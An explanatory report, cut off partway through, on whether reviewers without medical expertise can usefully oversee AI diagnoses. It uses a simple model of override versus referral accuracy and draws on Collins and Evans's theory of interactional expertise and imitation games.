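# Can people without domain expertise oversee AI-generated diagnoses?

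## What a reviewer of an AI diagnosis does, and how to measure what they add

An AI diagnosis is an AI system's hypothesis about what is wrong with a patient, a machine or a computer program. Human oversight means that a person, the reviewer, sees the diagnosis before it takes effect and can accept it, replace it or send the case to someone else. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

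The person reviewing an AI diagnosis may know little about the disease. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes both clinicians who use FDA-approved tools to identify skin conditions in images and non-experts who run a digital diagnosis on their own. A lay person, meaning someone with no training or practice in the field of the diagnosis, can approve a diagnosis as easily as a specialist can, but that approval may not make the outcome any safer. We can partly measure whether it does. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Software faults are a useful comparison because a programmer can often test a diagnosis in minutes by applying the proposed fix and rerunning the program.

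In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a patient with a dark mole on the forearm visits a small clinic that has no dermatologist. A clinic assistant, who has had an afternoon of training on the device and none in skin disease, photographs the mole through a magnifying lens and enters the patient's age. A few seconds later, the screen shows "melanoma", a skin cancer that can kill once it spreads, and prompts the assistant to approve or reject the result. If the assistant approves it, the clinic books a small operation to remove the mole, and a laboratory examines the tissue. Otherwise, the patient goes home.

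### Forming, evaluating and carrying a diagnosis

Before a mole is treated, someone has to form the hypothesis (think of melanoma at all), someone has to evaluate it (judge whether this mole is a melanoma), and someone has to carry it (pass it accurately between the AI and whoever acts on it). In the clinic, the software formed the hypothesis and the assistant carries it. The assistant is also expected to evaluate it before pressing the approve button.

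Whether it is harder to form a hypothesis or to evaluate it depends on the case. With the mole, everyone already knows the question is whether it is cancer, so nearly all the difficulty is in evaluating. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a case from a Boston hospital where forming the hypothesis was harder. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was failing. An OpenAI model working from the patient's records correctly proposed a different cause, a history of lupus, which is an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Thinking of lupus was the hard part, because once someone has suggested it, a physician can check for an inflamed heart. Similarly, a programmer may need a day to find the cause of a crash but only one run of the program to check a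 suggested cause.

Carrying a diagnosis is mostly clerical, but the assistant can still photograph the wrong mole, type 27 for 72, or tell the surgeon's office that the patient "has melanoma" when the screen gave only a probability. Avoiding these errors takes no medical knowledge, and even a specialist can make them when distracted. Evaluating a diagnosis is different. Sociologists have studied how far someone can evaluate a field's work without being able to do it. They distinguish contributory expertise (doing the work) from interactional expertise (talking and judging competently in the field's language), and the assistant has neither.

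### The tasks of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They describe it as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes. In one of their examples, a radiologist works with a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist spots a wrong output, judges that it could harm the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer also reviews patterns across many scans, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the uses where it fails.

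Nearly everyone in that example is a specialist of some kind. To see what a non-specialist could take over, it helps to cut the work by what it demands of the person who does it:

- Checking that the input is right and complete. Is this the right patient and the right mole, is the picture in focus, is the age correct?
- Judging the diagnosis, that is, saying whether the mole really is a melanoma.
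- Proposing an alternative when the AI's answer looks wrong.
- Referring doubtful cases, which means sending them to an expert without deciding them.
- Stopping the system when it misbehaves.
- Tracking outcomes, for instance by comparing each result with the laboratory's report on the tissue.

Only judging and proposing obviously require knowledge of dermatology. The assistant can see that a photograph is blurred without it. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, gives the user much the same job. If the image is poor or the output looks inconsistent with the scan, the user should pass the case to a radiologist and write down why. The software also sends cases it is uncertain about to manual review. But noticing that an output is inconsistent with a scan takes some ability to read scans, so the case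 study expects overseers to understand the scanning workflow as well as the AI.

Stopping and tracking depend less on the individual than on the clinic. A reviewer who switches a system off needs another way to treat waiting patients, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes of clinicians who examine the gut with AI help. Those clinicians also cannot inspect the developer's training data, or detect on their own that the system's performance is drifting as patients and equipment change. Developers and hospitals have to do that work. Gaube and colleagues likewise separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone watches many outputs over days or weeks and may have the system retrained. The clinic assistant could contribute to systemic oversight by keeping a complete log.

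Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions for proper review in a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, enough time to weigh each result, the authority to dispute the system's recommendations, and the practical ability to step in. The assistant lacks time if the next patient is due in two minutes, authority if the clinic treats rejecting a result as insubordination, and the practical ability to step in if the nearest dermatologist has no appointments for months.

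The knowledge in that list is about the system. An assistant could learn when the software tends to fail, have half an hour per patient and be free to reject its output, yet still be unable to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole. Other accounts of oversight come closer to addressing this gap. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require "suitable epistemic access" alongside enough causal power over the system and its effects. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring down further: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A sharp photograph of the mole makes the cues available, and the assistant may even notice the ragged border. But a lay reviewer will struggle to interpret it, and neither time nor authority helps with that.

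A review can look fine on paper even when the reviewer lacks what they need to do it. Abulibdeh et al. (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that the human in the loop in health care works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from seriously questioning outputs. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people are more willing to accept AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved, and warns that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor signed it, even when the signature made it no more accurate. It is therefore worth measuring what a given reviewer adds, which depends heavily on how good the AI already was.

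### How well AI systems diagnose

AI systems have outperformed physicians in recent comparisons. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes an October 2026 study in *Science* that tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of doctors, on simulated cases. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of complex published cases and 80.3% of emergency department cases, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for generalist physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of real emergency cases and physicians did so in 55%, though the model worked only from text and did not have to examine patients.

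### When an override helps

Suppose the diagnosis has only two possible answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole. Rejecting the AI's answer then means choosing the other one, so every rejection is an override, in which the reviewer's answer replaces the AI's. Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Let c be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong diagnoses that the reviewer rejects, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of its right diagnoses that the reviewer rejects.

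The AI is right in a share p of cases, and the reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − f of those standing. It is wrong in a share 1 − p, and the reviewer puts a fraction c of those right. Adding the two gives

accuracy after overrides = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The reviewer improves on the AI alone only if this exceeds p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves (1 − p)c > pf, or

c/f > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for every wrong one, so it rises as the AI gets more accurate. It is 5 at 83.3% accuracy, about what MAI-DxO scored on the published cases, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. When the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer has 19 chances to change a right answer to a wrong one for each chance to correct a wrong one. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

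In-Mind describes an imaginary system, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and asks how often doctors who diagnose 80% correctly can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To apply the formula, suppose each case has two possible diagnoses, and a doctor diagnoses independently and overrides DocBot whenever they disagree. The doctor then rejects 80% of DocBot's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a ratio of 4, below the break-even ratio of 9. Accuracy drops from 90% to 80% because the doctor's own answer now stands in every case.

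A less accurate reviewer can still help by overriding the AI only when very sure. If the same doctor does this, and so rejects 20% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, the ratio is 20 and accuracy rises from 90% to 91.1%. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when the human and the AI together do better than either alone. Overriding this selectively is hard, because the doctor has to know which of their own doubts to trust. According to In-Mind's summary of the research, human involvement generally tends to lower the accuracy of AI-based decisions, and joint decisions rarely beat the AI working alone.

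Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which makes sense because signal detection theory measures how well someone can tell signal from noise separately from how readily they raise the alarm. If a clinic tells its assistant to be more suspicious, the assistant will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Catching more errors without raising more false alarms requires better information or more skill at reading it.

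Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* describes it as a propensity to value and rely too much on a computer's analyses over those of human beings. It shows up in the formula as a low catch rate. A reviewer who approves everything has c = 0 and f = 0, so the final accuracy is exactly p and the review adds only the reassurance to patients. Accuracy is still higher with this reviewer than with a conscientious one whose ratio falls short of break-even.

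### Referring a case instead of deciding it

Suppose the clinic's AI is 95% accurate and the assistant reviews its diagnoses of 1,000 moles, with a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. These invented numbers describe an assistant with a real but modest ability to spot errors, who is twice as likely to flag a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

The AI gets 950 moles right and 50 wrong. The assistant rejects 20 of the wrong answers and 190 of the right ones. If each rejection overrides the AI's diagnosis, the clinic gains 20 correct diagnoses and loses 190, so accuracy falls from 95% to 78%.

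Suppose instead that the assistant cannot override the AI and sends the same 210 moles to an expert who is always right. The expert corrects the 20 errors and confirms the other 190 answers. Accuracy rises to 97%, even though the assistant knows no more than before.

That doesn't yet prove the assistant is useful, because the expert did all the correcting. The clinic could have sent the expert 210 moles chosen at random instead. This random audit is the baseline a referring reviewer has to beat. A random 21% of the cases would include about 21% of the errors, or 10 to 11 of the 50.

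| What happens to the 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| The assistant overrides 210 | 20 | 190 | 78% |
| The assistant refers 210 to a perfect expert | 20 | 0 | 97% |
| A perfect expert audits 210 at random | about 10 | 0 | about 96% |

The assistant finds roughly twice as many errors as a random audit would for the same amount of the expert's time. More generally, if a share p of the AI's diagnoses are right, and the assistant refers a share f of the right ones and a share c of the wrong ones, then the assistant refers a share pf + (1 − p)c of all cases and catches a share c of the errors. A random audit of the same size would catch a share pf + (1 − p)c of the errors. Referral therefore beats the audit when c > pf + (1 − p)c, which simplifies to c > f, meaning that the assistant refers wrong diagnoses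 at a higher rate than right ones.

The threshold for referring a diagnosis to an expert stays at 1 whatever the AI's accuracy, while the threshold for overriding one is p/(1 − p), which rises without limit as systems improve. The same person can therefore do harm by overriding diagnoses and good by referring them. But referring takes expert time. In the example, the expert reviews 190 correct diagnoses to find 20 wrong ones, and a clinic with no dermatologist within reach can't refer cases at all.

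A random audit can also establish the correct diagnosis in cases that nobody doubted, which referral cannot do and which is needed to estimate p, c and f. When the AI answers "harmless" and the assistant agrees, the patient goes home, no tissue is sent to a laboratory, and any error goes unnoticed until the cancer becomes apparent. A clinic that checks only flagged cases will learn how often its assistant raises a false alarm, but not how often the AI and the assistant both miss a cancer. Even a small audit of unflagged cases lets the clinic estimate how often that happens.

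### What the simple model leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally, but sending a patient home with a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 moles are melanomas and that the AI gets 95% of each kind right. It finds 19 melanomas and misses 1, clears 931 harmless moles, and wrongly labels the other 49 as melanomas. It still makes 50 errors, but 49 of them are among its 68 "melanoma" results. Only 19 of those results are right, so their break-even ratio is 19/49, or about 0.4, and the assistant's ratio of 2 seems ample. Of the 932 "harmless" results, 931 are right and 1 is wrong, so their break-even ratio is 931.

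If one missed melanoma counts as much as 20 needless operations, overriding a correct "melanoma" result does 20 times the harm that overriding a false one prevents. The required ratio then rises to about 8 for "melanoma" results and falls to about 47 for "harmless" ones, and the assistant doesn't reach either. In this clinic, approving a "melanoma" result leads to a laboratory test anyway, so for those results only the reject button can lead to lasting harm. A designer who saw these figures might well replace it with a "refer" button.

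Experts make mistakes too. The AI is right about 190 of the 210 moles that the assistant flags, or 90.5%. If the expert's verdict replaces the AI's, referral raises accuracy only if the expert is right more often than that on the same moles. An expert who is right 80% of the time would get 168 of the 210 right, and the clinic's overall accuracy would fall to 92.8%. Doctors judging from pictures can do worse. *AI outperformed every dermatologist* (2020) reports an earlier test in which 157 dermatologists in Germany judged 100 magnified images, 20 of melanomas and 80 of ordinary moles. Junior, senior and chief physicians on average recognised between 73% and 75% of the melanomas and cleared between 58% and 69% of the harmless moles. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can order a biopsy, which comes much closer to always being right than judging by eye does.

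It also matters whether the expert and the AI fail on the same cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a company-run test in which eight physicians and five AI systems were given 150 simulated primary-care consultations. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 57% of cases and the AI systems' in 67% to 82%. All five systems missed the same eight cases, and in seven of them, every physician who took the case missed it too. Eight cases are very few, but they are the sort for which a hospital would want a second opinion.

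*Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared an algorithm with dermatologists across several clinics. The algorithm was significantly more accurate on lesions about which the dermatologists tended to be unsure, but the dermatologists were significantly better on acral skin, such as the palms and soles. The clinic assistant cannot diagnose a mole but can see that it is on the sole of a foot. If the clinic's software has the same weakness, a rule that sends all moles on acral skin to a dermatologist would give the assistant a catch rate above their false-alarm rate without requiring them to judge the mole.

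Finally, most diagnostic questions have more than two possible answers, so a reviewer who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the preprint of the study with real emergency cases, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) also gave an early OpenAI reasoning model 143 difficult published cases and asked it for a list of candidate diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 52% of cases and somewhere on it in 78.3%. In about a quarter of the cases, then, a reviewer could have corrected the model's first answer by evaluating the other diagnoses on its list. In more than a fifth, the correct diagnosis was not on the list, and someone would have had to come up with it.

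To account for this, the formula needs another term, g, the chance that a reviewer who rejects a wrong diagnosis replaces it with the right one. Accuracy after overrides becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)cg, and the break-even ratio becomes p/((1 − p)g). For a reviewer who finds the right replacement one time in four, the break-even ratio at 95% accuracy rises from 19 to 76. For a lay person reviewing a case of unexplained fever, g may be close to zero. Hardly any catch rate would then let overrides improve accuracy, and a rejection helps only if the case goes to someone who can think of another diagnosis.

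## Kinds of expertise and what each lets a person judge

How many wrong diagnoses a reviewer catches depends a good deal on what the reviewer knows, which can range from nothing about skin disease to as much as a dermatologist. In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, classified kinds of expertise in what they called a periodic table of expertises. They wanted to settle who has a legitimate claim to take part in technical decisions. Their book was not about AI diagnosis, but overseeing AI diagnoses raises much the same question of how well people can judge work they cannot do.

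### From beer mats to practice

The table starts with beer-mat knowledge, which the reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes as what a person needs to answer pub quiz questions. It doesn't let anyone do anything. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a summary of the table, gives the example that knowing how the bishop moves doesn't make someone a chess player. A clinic assistant who can recite that a ragged border is a warning sign has beer-mat knowledge of melanoma. Popular understanding, which comes from serious journalism and popular books, goes deeper. Someone with it could explain why a melanoma becomes so dangerous once it spreads, and would do reasonably well where the science is settled.

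The next kind is primary source knowledge, which people get by reading research papers without meeting the researchers. A patient who has read fifty papers on their own rare disease has this knowledge and can easily mistake it for expertise. Such a reader can't tell which papers specialists take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking around the field and finding that nobody else had read it. To an outsider the paper looks like a candidate for a Nobel Prize, but Weber's colleagues ignored it because his credibility had fallen so low.

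A far more harmful case occurred in medicine when Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, declined to distribute antiretroviral drugs and pointed to disputes on the internet as proof that scientists disagreed about them. Specialists in fact agreed strongly that the drugs worked (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016, *Expertise revisited II*).

A person can reach this level of expertise alone, using only a screen. Interactional expertise, or fluency in a field's language, takes long contact with the people who speak it. A sociologist who had spent ten years in dermatology clinics might have it. Dermatologists have contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work, and they normally have interactional expertise as well.

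### Judging experts and their work

The table also covers the ways people judge experts. Ubiquitous discrimination is the everyday sense of whether someone seems honest and competent, as when a patient distrusts a doctor who gives evasive answers. Collins and colleagues consider it too unreliable to count as a technical contribution. Local discrimination draws on special knowledge of the people or the place. Residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England doubted official reassurances because they knew its operators had not been fully open in the past. A nurse might likewise distrust a run of AI results because they know that one colleague never cleans the lens. The residents and the nurse both use knowledge about people to judge a technical claim. Collins and Weinel call this "transmuted expertise", and it overlaps with the "indirect cues" that the philosopher Alvin Goldman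 describes.

Other kinds of judgement need some grasp of the subject. One is technical connoisseurship, which comes from long familiarity with the products of a skill. For example, an architect can tell good tiling from bad without being able to tile. Similarly, a surgeon who has acted on thousands of radiology reports may be able to tell a careful report from a careless one without being able to read the scan.

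People use downward discrimination to spot the mistakes of those who know less than they do. Collins and colleagues mention a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Someone who knows only a little science can see the error. Similarly, a nurse with no training in cancer could reject an AI diagnosis of prostate cancer in a patient who has no prostate.

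Finally, referred expertise is experience from one field applied in another, as when a physicist runs a telescope project. Part of it is knowing how specialists behave, such as how far to discount a scientist who insists that only their own method works. The technical part transfers only once the person has learned the new field's language. A cardiologist who takes over a skin-imaging service would recognise an oversold diagnostic tool on the first day, but could not safely apply their knowledge of errors in heart scans until they had learned how dermatologists talk about moles.

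### Language without practice

The table assumes that someone can understand a practice without ever practising it, an idea many philosophers reject. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call it the separation principle. A community must play tennis to have a language of tennis, but one person can learn that language from players and come to understand the game through it. By "understand", Collins and Evans mean something that shows in conversation, not a physical skill such as serving, which nobody learns by talking about it.

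One of their examples is Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently about a world she had hardly been able to handle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against Collins for years that this sort of understanding requires taking part physically.

Collins and Evans also proposed a bolder version, the strong interactional hypothesis, which states that a person who has only the language can, in principle, become so fluent that no test in words alone would distinguish them from a practitioner. They meant it as a conjecture for others to try to refute, and they admit that they didn't really believe it when they began testing it. The restriction to words matters for diagnosis because the hypothesis does not cover a test that requires looking at a mole.

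### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, modelled on the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge from some group puts written questions to two hidden people, a real member of the group and a pretender. If the judge can't tell which is which, the pretender has learned to talk like a member.

Blind people are much better at pretending to be sighted than sighted people are at pretending to be blind. Collins attributes this to exposure, because blind people spend their lives among sighted people's talk, while few sighted people spend much time among blind people. In one game, a sighted judge asked how accurately a person can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line. The blind participant answered that tennis players are often badly placed to judge because they are not parallel with the line,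 and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre (Collins and Evans, 2016, *A thousand words is worth a picture*).

The best-known game tested Collins himself. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with any other group. After nearly a decade of this contact, one physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was Collins's. Seven could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist. Jim Giles reported the result in *Nature* in July 2006, and UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gives the same figures as Collins. Rivelles (2006) instead reports in *Another hoax in physics?* that seven of the nine chose Collins.

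The rules helped the sociologist. The organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones such as who had supervised the player's PhD, and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The reviewer in Physics World objects that a single mathematical problem would have exposed him. Collins and Evans answer that physicists don't do mathematics when they talk in meetings or judge grant proposals either. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to the work. At the least, the ban means that the game tests how well someone can talk about physics, much as an oral dermatology exam without patients or images would test how well a candidate can talk about skin disease.

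By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year and wanted to know how much expertise he had lost. He and eight other people answered eight new questions, and several groups marked the answers without knowing who wrote them. Each answer earned 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. The "nearby physicists" in the table were astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists, and the "informed" social scientists already knew Collins's work.

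| Who answered | Marks from 4 specialists | Marks from 2 informed social scientists | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 nearby physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists still placed Collins close to themselves and well above everyone else. The marks people gave matter more for oversight than the marks they received. Collins remarks that recognising a right answer takes nearly as much understanding as producing one, and markers who knew less were worse at it. The two social scientists with no connection to the field gave all four groups between 17 and 20. If a clinic assistant saw as little difference between good and bad diagnoses, the cases they referred would contain no more errors than cases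 picked at random. However, there were only two of these markers, and they had no training for the task.

Collins's own mistakes show how interactional expertise can go out of date. On a question about why someone might build a detector underground, he was sure that he was right and the physicists were wrong. He remembered that moving air changes the gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors, and that even a shallow tunnel helps with this. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found the effect to be small and turned their attention to tiny ripples in the ground. Collins had missed the change, so he marked down correct answers, and a reviewer whose knowledge is similarly out of date raises false alarms in the same way.

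### What it takes to argue with a specialist

An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, illustrates the standard better than the scores do. Collins and Evans reprint part of it. LIGO was a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long, and Barish's team had a prototype with 40-metre arms. Collins, repeating a disaffected LIGO scientist's argument, said Barish needed more research on noise in the prototype before building the large detectors. Barish replied that the prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO required, and that making the arms 100 times as long would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

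In his notes on the transcript, Collins stops at the point where Barish seems to have won and asks his readers what they would say next. He tells them that if they have followed the physics but can't think of a reply, they have less interactional expertise than he does, even if his clear explanations have made them feel that they know as much.

In fact he asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", meaning set up to build up more light inside the instrument. It had not been, and Barish agreed that the full-size detectors would need this to get enough light. So LIGO would run in a configuration that had not been fully explored on the prototype. Asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration, Barish said "Of course", but he classed it as technical noise, which takes hard work to remove and does not threaten the design.

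Someone who reviews an AI diagnosis by reading the AI's explanation may be able to follow the argument without being able to answer it, which is a serious problem. Collins and Evans were warning about popular accounts of science, and extending their warning to software is an inference. But language models write very clear explanations, and a lay reviewer who finds one convincing has learned mainly that it is well written. The reviewer would learn more by considering what question a doctor would ask next.

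Collins did not think that holding his own entitled him to a say in the decision. Barish was accountable for the detectors, and Collins thought the scientists with that responsibility should make the judgement about noise.

### Can someone evaluate work they cannot do?

Collins and Evans believe that people use interactional expertise all the time. They argue that managers of technical projects work largely through it and that peer review would be impossible without it. Even practitioners depend on it, since each specialist in a large field practises only one or two of its skills and understands the others' work through talk. Collins (2020) argues in *Interactional Imogen* that someone fluent in a field's language can make practical judgements as good as those of people who do the work. If that holds in medicine, someone could review diagnoses well without ever having made one.

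The reviewer in Physics World disagrees, and would rather have a gravitational-wave paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. A physicist brings experience with instruments and data as well as mathematics. Collins's 2015 test is slightly relevant here, because he later asked two physicists from distant specialties to mark the same answers. The first gave the real specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The second gave all four groups between 17 and 19, which Collins calls close to random. Collins distinguished the specialists from the other respondents far more sharply than either physicist did. But the first physicist did distinguish Collins from the real specialists, which the specialists themselves had barely done, and Collins found this puzzling. Marking short answers is also easier than refereeing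 a paper, which can depend on a calculation that Collins could not do.

Peer review is limited evidence that people can judge work they do not do themselves, because most referees practise in or near the field they judge. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how to classify reviewers and committee members, since these people clearly contribute to a field even when they are mainly using its language. Project managers are a better example because they make consequential technical judgements about work that others carry out, although they have specialists around them who can correct them.

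### The critics

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) argue in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that Collins and Evans are too strict in treating the imitation game as the mark of interactional expertise. This test excludes people who have something useful to offer but don't sound like specialists. Plaisance and Kennedy prefer a definition from 2002, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with specialists and analyse their work sociologically, and they value outsiders for their different perspectives.

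Collins and Evans reply that they never required people to pass the game. They say that people who claim interactional expertise should ask where they would fail such a test and whether those failures matter for what they want to do. They worry more about a loose definition, which would admit anyone with strong views and a stake in the matter. They point to parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. These parents were deeply engaged, but they had not spent time among researchers and could not tell which papers to discount.

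The stricter standard seems right for someone who only approves or rejects diagnoses. A research team may gain from an unusual perspective, but a reviewer has to tell right answers from wrong ones. A looser category of expertise might suit someone whose job is to raise queries. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes one for humanities scholars who work in laboratories and need to know enough to ask questions that make scientists reflect on the ethics of their work.

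Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction useful but says it is inconsistent and needlessly vague. He separates the ability to collaborate across fields from the mere ability to pass an imitation game. He notes that students learn much of a field's language from courses and teaching assistants, and sees no reason in principle why a basic level of interactional expertise could not come from written sources alone. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, accept that this sort of learning gives people a limited competence. They deny that it teaches which problems matter or which papers are out of date, because that knowledge belongs to the specialist community and changes with it. A hospital could train reviewers with a good course if Goddiksen is right, but would have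 to place them among specialists for years and keep them there if Reyes-Galindo and Duarte are right.

In 2016, Ribeiro and Lima argued that what people understand of a practice depends on how they have been immersed in it, and that there was no example of anyone acquiring full interactional expertise through talk alone. Even Collins had visited the gravitational-wave detectors. Collins and Evans answer that walking past four kilometres of concrete-covered pipe teaches a visitor almost nothing about gravitational waves, and that seeing a practice may speed up learning without being necessary for it. Their best evidence is the experiment with blind players, who can't have learned about line calls by watching. This evidence is good but imperfect, because the players lost their sight in early childhood, not at birth.

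Ribeiro and Lima also observed that an imitation game measures the judge's skill at asking revealing questions as much as the pretender's knowledge, and Collins and Evans accept that the judge matters. This weakens any single result, including Collins's own. The nine physicists may have been puzzled partly because the seven questions were poorly chosen.

A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) made the more practical complaint that the book doesn't help a patient or a juror tell which fields are relevant to a problem, which experts to trust or how much interactional expertise is enough. The typology works best when a problem clearly belongs to one specialty. It was not clear at the outset which specialty to ask about the Boston patient whose blood clot turned out to be caused by lupus.

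### What the theory predicts for each oversight task

Applying these categories to the clinic means going beyond what Collins and Evans wrote, further for some tasks than for others.

Checking the input should need little more than everyday competence. Collins and colleagues say that people can contribute to technical work with no expertise in its field, for example by analysing a data set as instructed. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe technicians in climate laboratories who wash sediment cores and prepare samples without knowing the theory behind them. It is safe to infer that photographing the right mole and passing on the result accurately are jobs of this kind. But deciding whether an MRI scan is good enough to diagnose from would take someone who works with MRI.

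Judging some diagnoses depends on perception, but the Boston case could be argued in words. A reviewer would need to know whether lupus can inflame the heart, whether the timing fits, and what finding would count against it, all of which doctors discuss. Collins claims that fluent outsiders judge as well as practitioners. Applying that claim to medical diagnosis is an inference, and even if it holds, it helps only people who have had years of contact with the field. A lay reviewer is more like the two social scientists who gave everyone the same marks.

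Assessing a mole requires seeing it. The blind player who talked sensibly about line calls could not have made one. Collins says explicitly that talk does not confer practical skills, and he compares physicists' skills to riding a bicycle. He does not discuss reading medical images, so placing it among those skills is again an inference. It fits the early imitation games, though, in which even ordinary colour vision counted as contributory expertise, a classification that annoyed the reviewer in American Scientist. If the inference is right, a person with only interactional expertise could check whether irregular colour and a ragged border support a diagnosis of melanoma, but could not reliably check whether a particular mole has them. They would therefore not notice if an AI explanation misdescribed the picture.

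A lay reviewer can make one kind of judgment, rejecting impossible diagnoses, such as prostate cancer in someone without a prostate. This is a minimal form of downward discrimination. Such a reviewer will catch few errors but will hardly ever reject a right answer, so their overrides could still help. The gain would be small, since a good system seldom makes errors this obvious.

The sociologists disagree about whether people who have only a field's language can propose alternatives. Collins and Evans hold that such people will not normally contribute new knowledge, though they may prompt practitioners to think of something. Plaisance and Kennedy expect them to contribute directly. Collins's argument with Barish supports a position somewhere in between, because Collins raised a possible source of noise that Barish had to concede, but he had got the underlying worry from LIGO's own scientists.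 Similarly, a non-doctor fluent in the language of medicine might remember that a specialist had once suspected lupus in a similar patient, but a lay reviewer has little chance of coming up with lupus unprompted.

Referral requires less expertise, but the 2015 marks suggest that lay people judging by a diagnosis's content are no more likely to flag wrong diagnoses than right ones. They might do better through local discrimination, for example if they know that the lens was dirty or that the software performs poorly on the soles of the feet. Collins and colleagues argue that local knowledge can legitimately change a technical conclusion when it shows that someone has not done the work properly. This report infers from their argument that people could also use local knowledge to choose which AI diagnoses to refer.

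The decision to stop the system involves two questions that Collins and colleagues separate. People with the relevant expertise should judge whether the AI has become less accurate, since that is a technical question. Patients and managers have a legitimate say in how much risk the clinic should accept while it finds out, because that depends on priorities. Collins and colleagues add that whistle-blowers need only enough technical expertise to recognise a breach of the shared standards. By extension, the clinic assistant could rightly raise the alarm if they discovered that nobody had looked at the flagged cases for a month.

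Tracking outcomes seems to require the least expertise, at least when a laboratory has reported on the tissue. Checking whether the AI's diagnosis of "melanoma" matches the laboratory's finding of "benign" takes care but very little medical knowledge. People who know both the software and the disease would need to decide what to do about a pattern of mismatches. Collins and Evans do not discuss outcome tracking, but it resembles the data analysis that outsiders can supply while the field's experts take responsibility for interpreting it.

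### What patients know

Patients don't fit neatly on a scale that runs from knowing a few facts about skin disease to being a dermatologist, because a patient may know nothing about skin disease and still be the only person who knows that a mole changed in March. Collins and Evans account for this kind of knowledge by drawing on Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose pastures were contaminated by fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists focused on how radioactive isotopes behave in soil and vegetation, and left out what the farmers knew about how sheep graze and how hill farms run.

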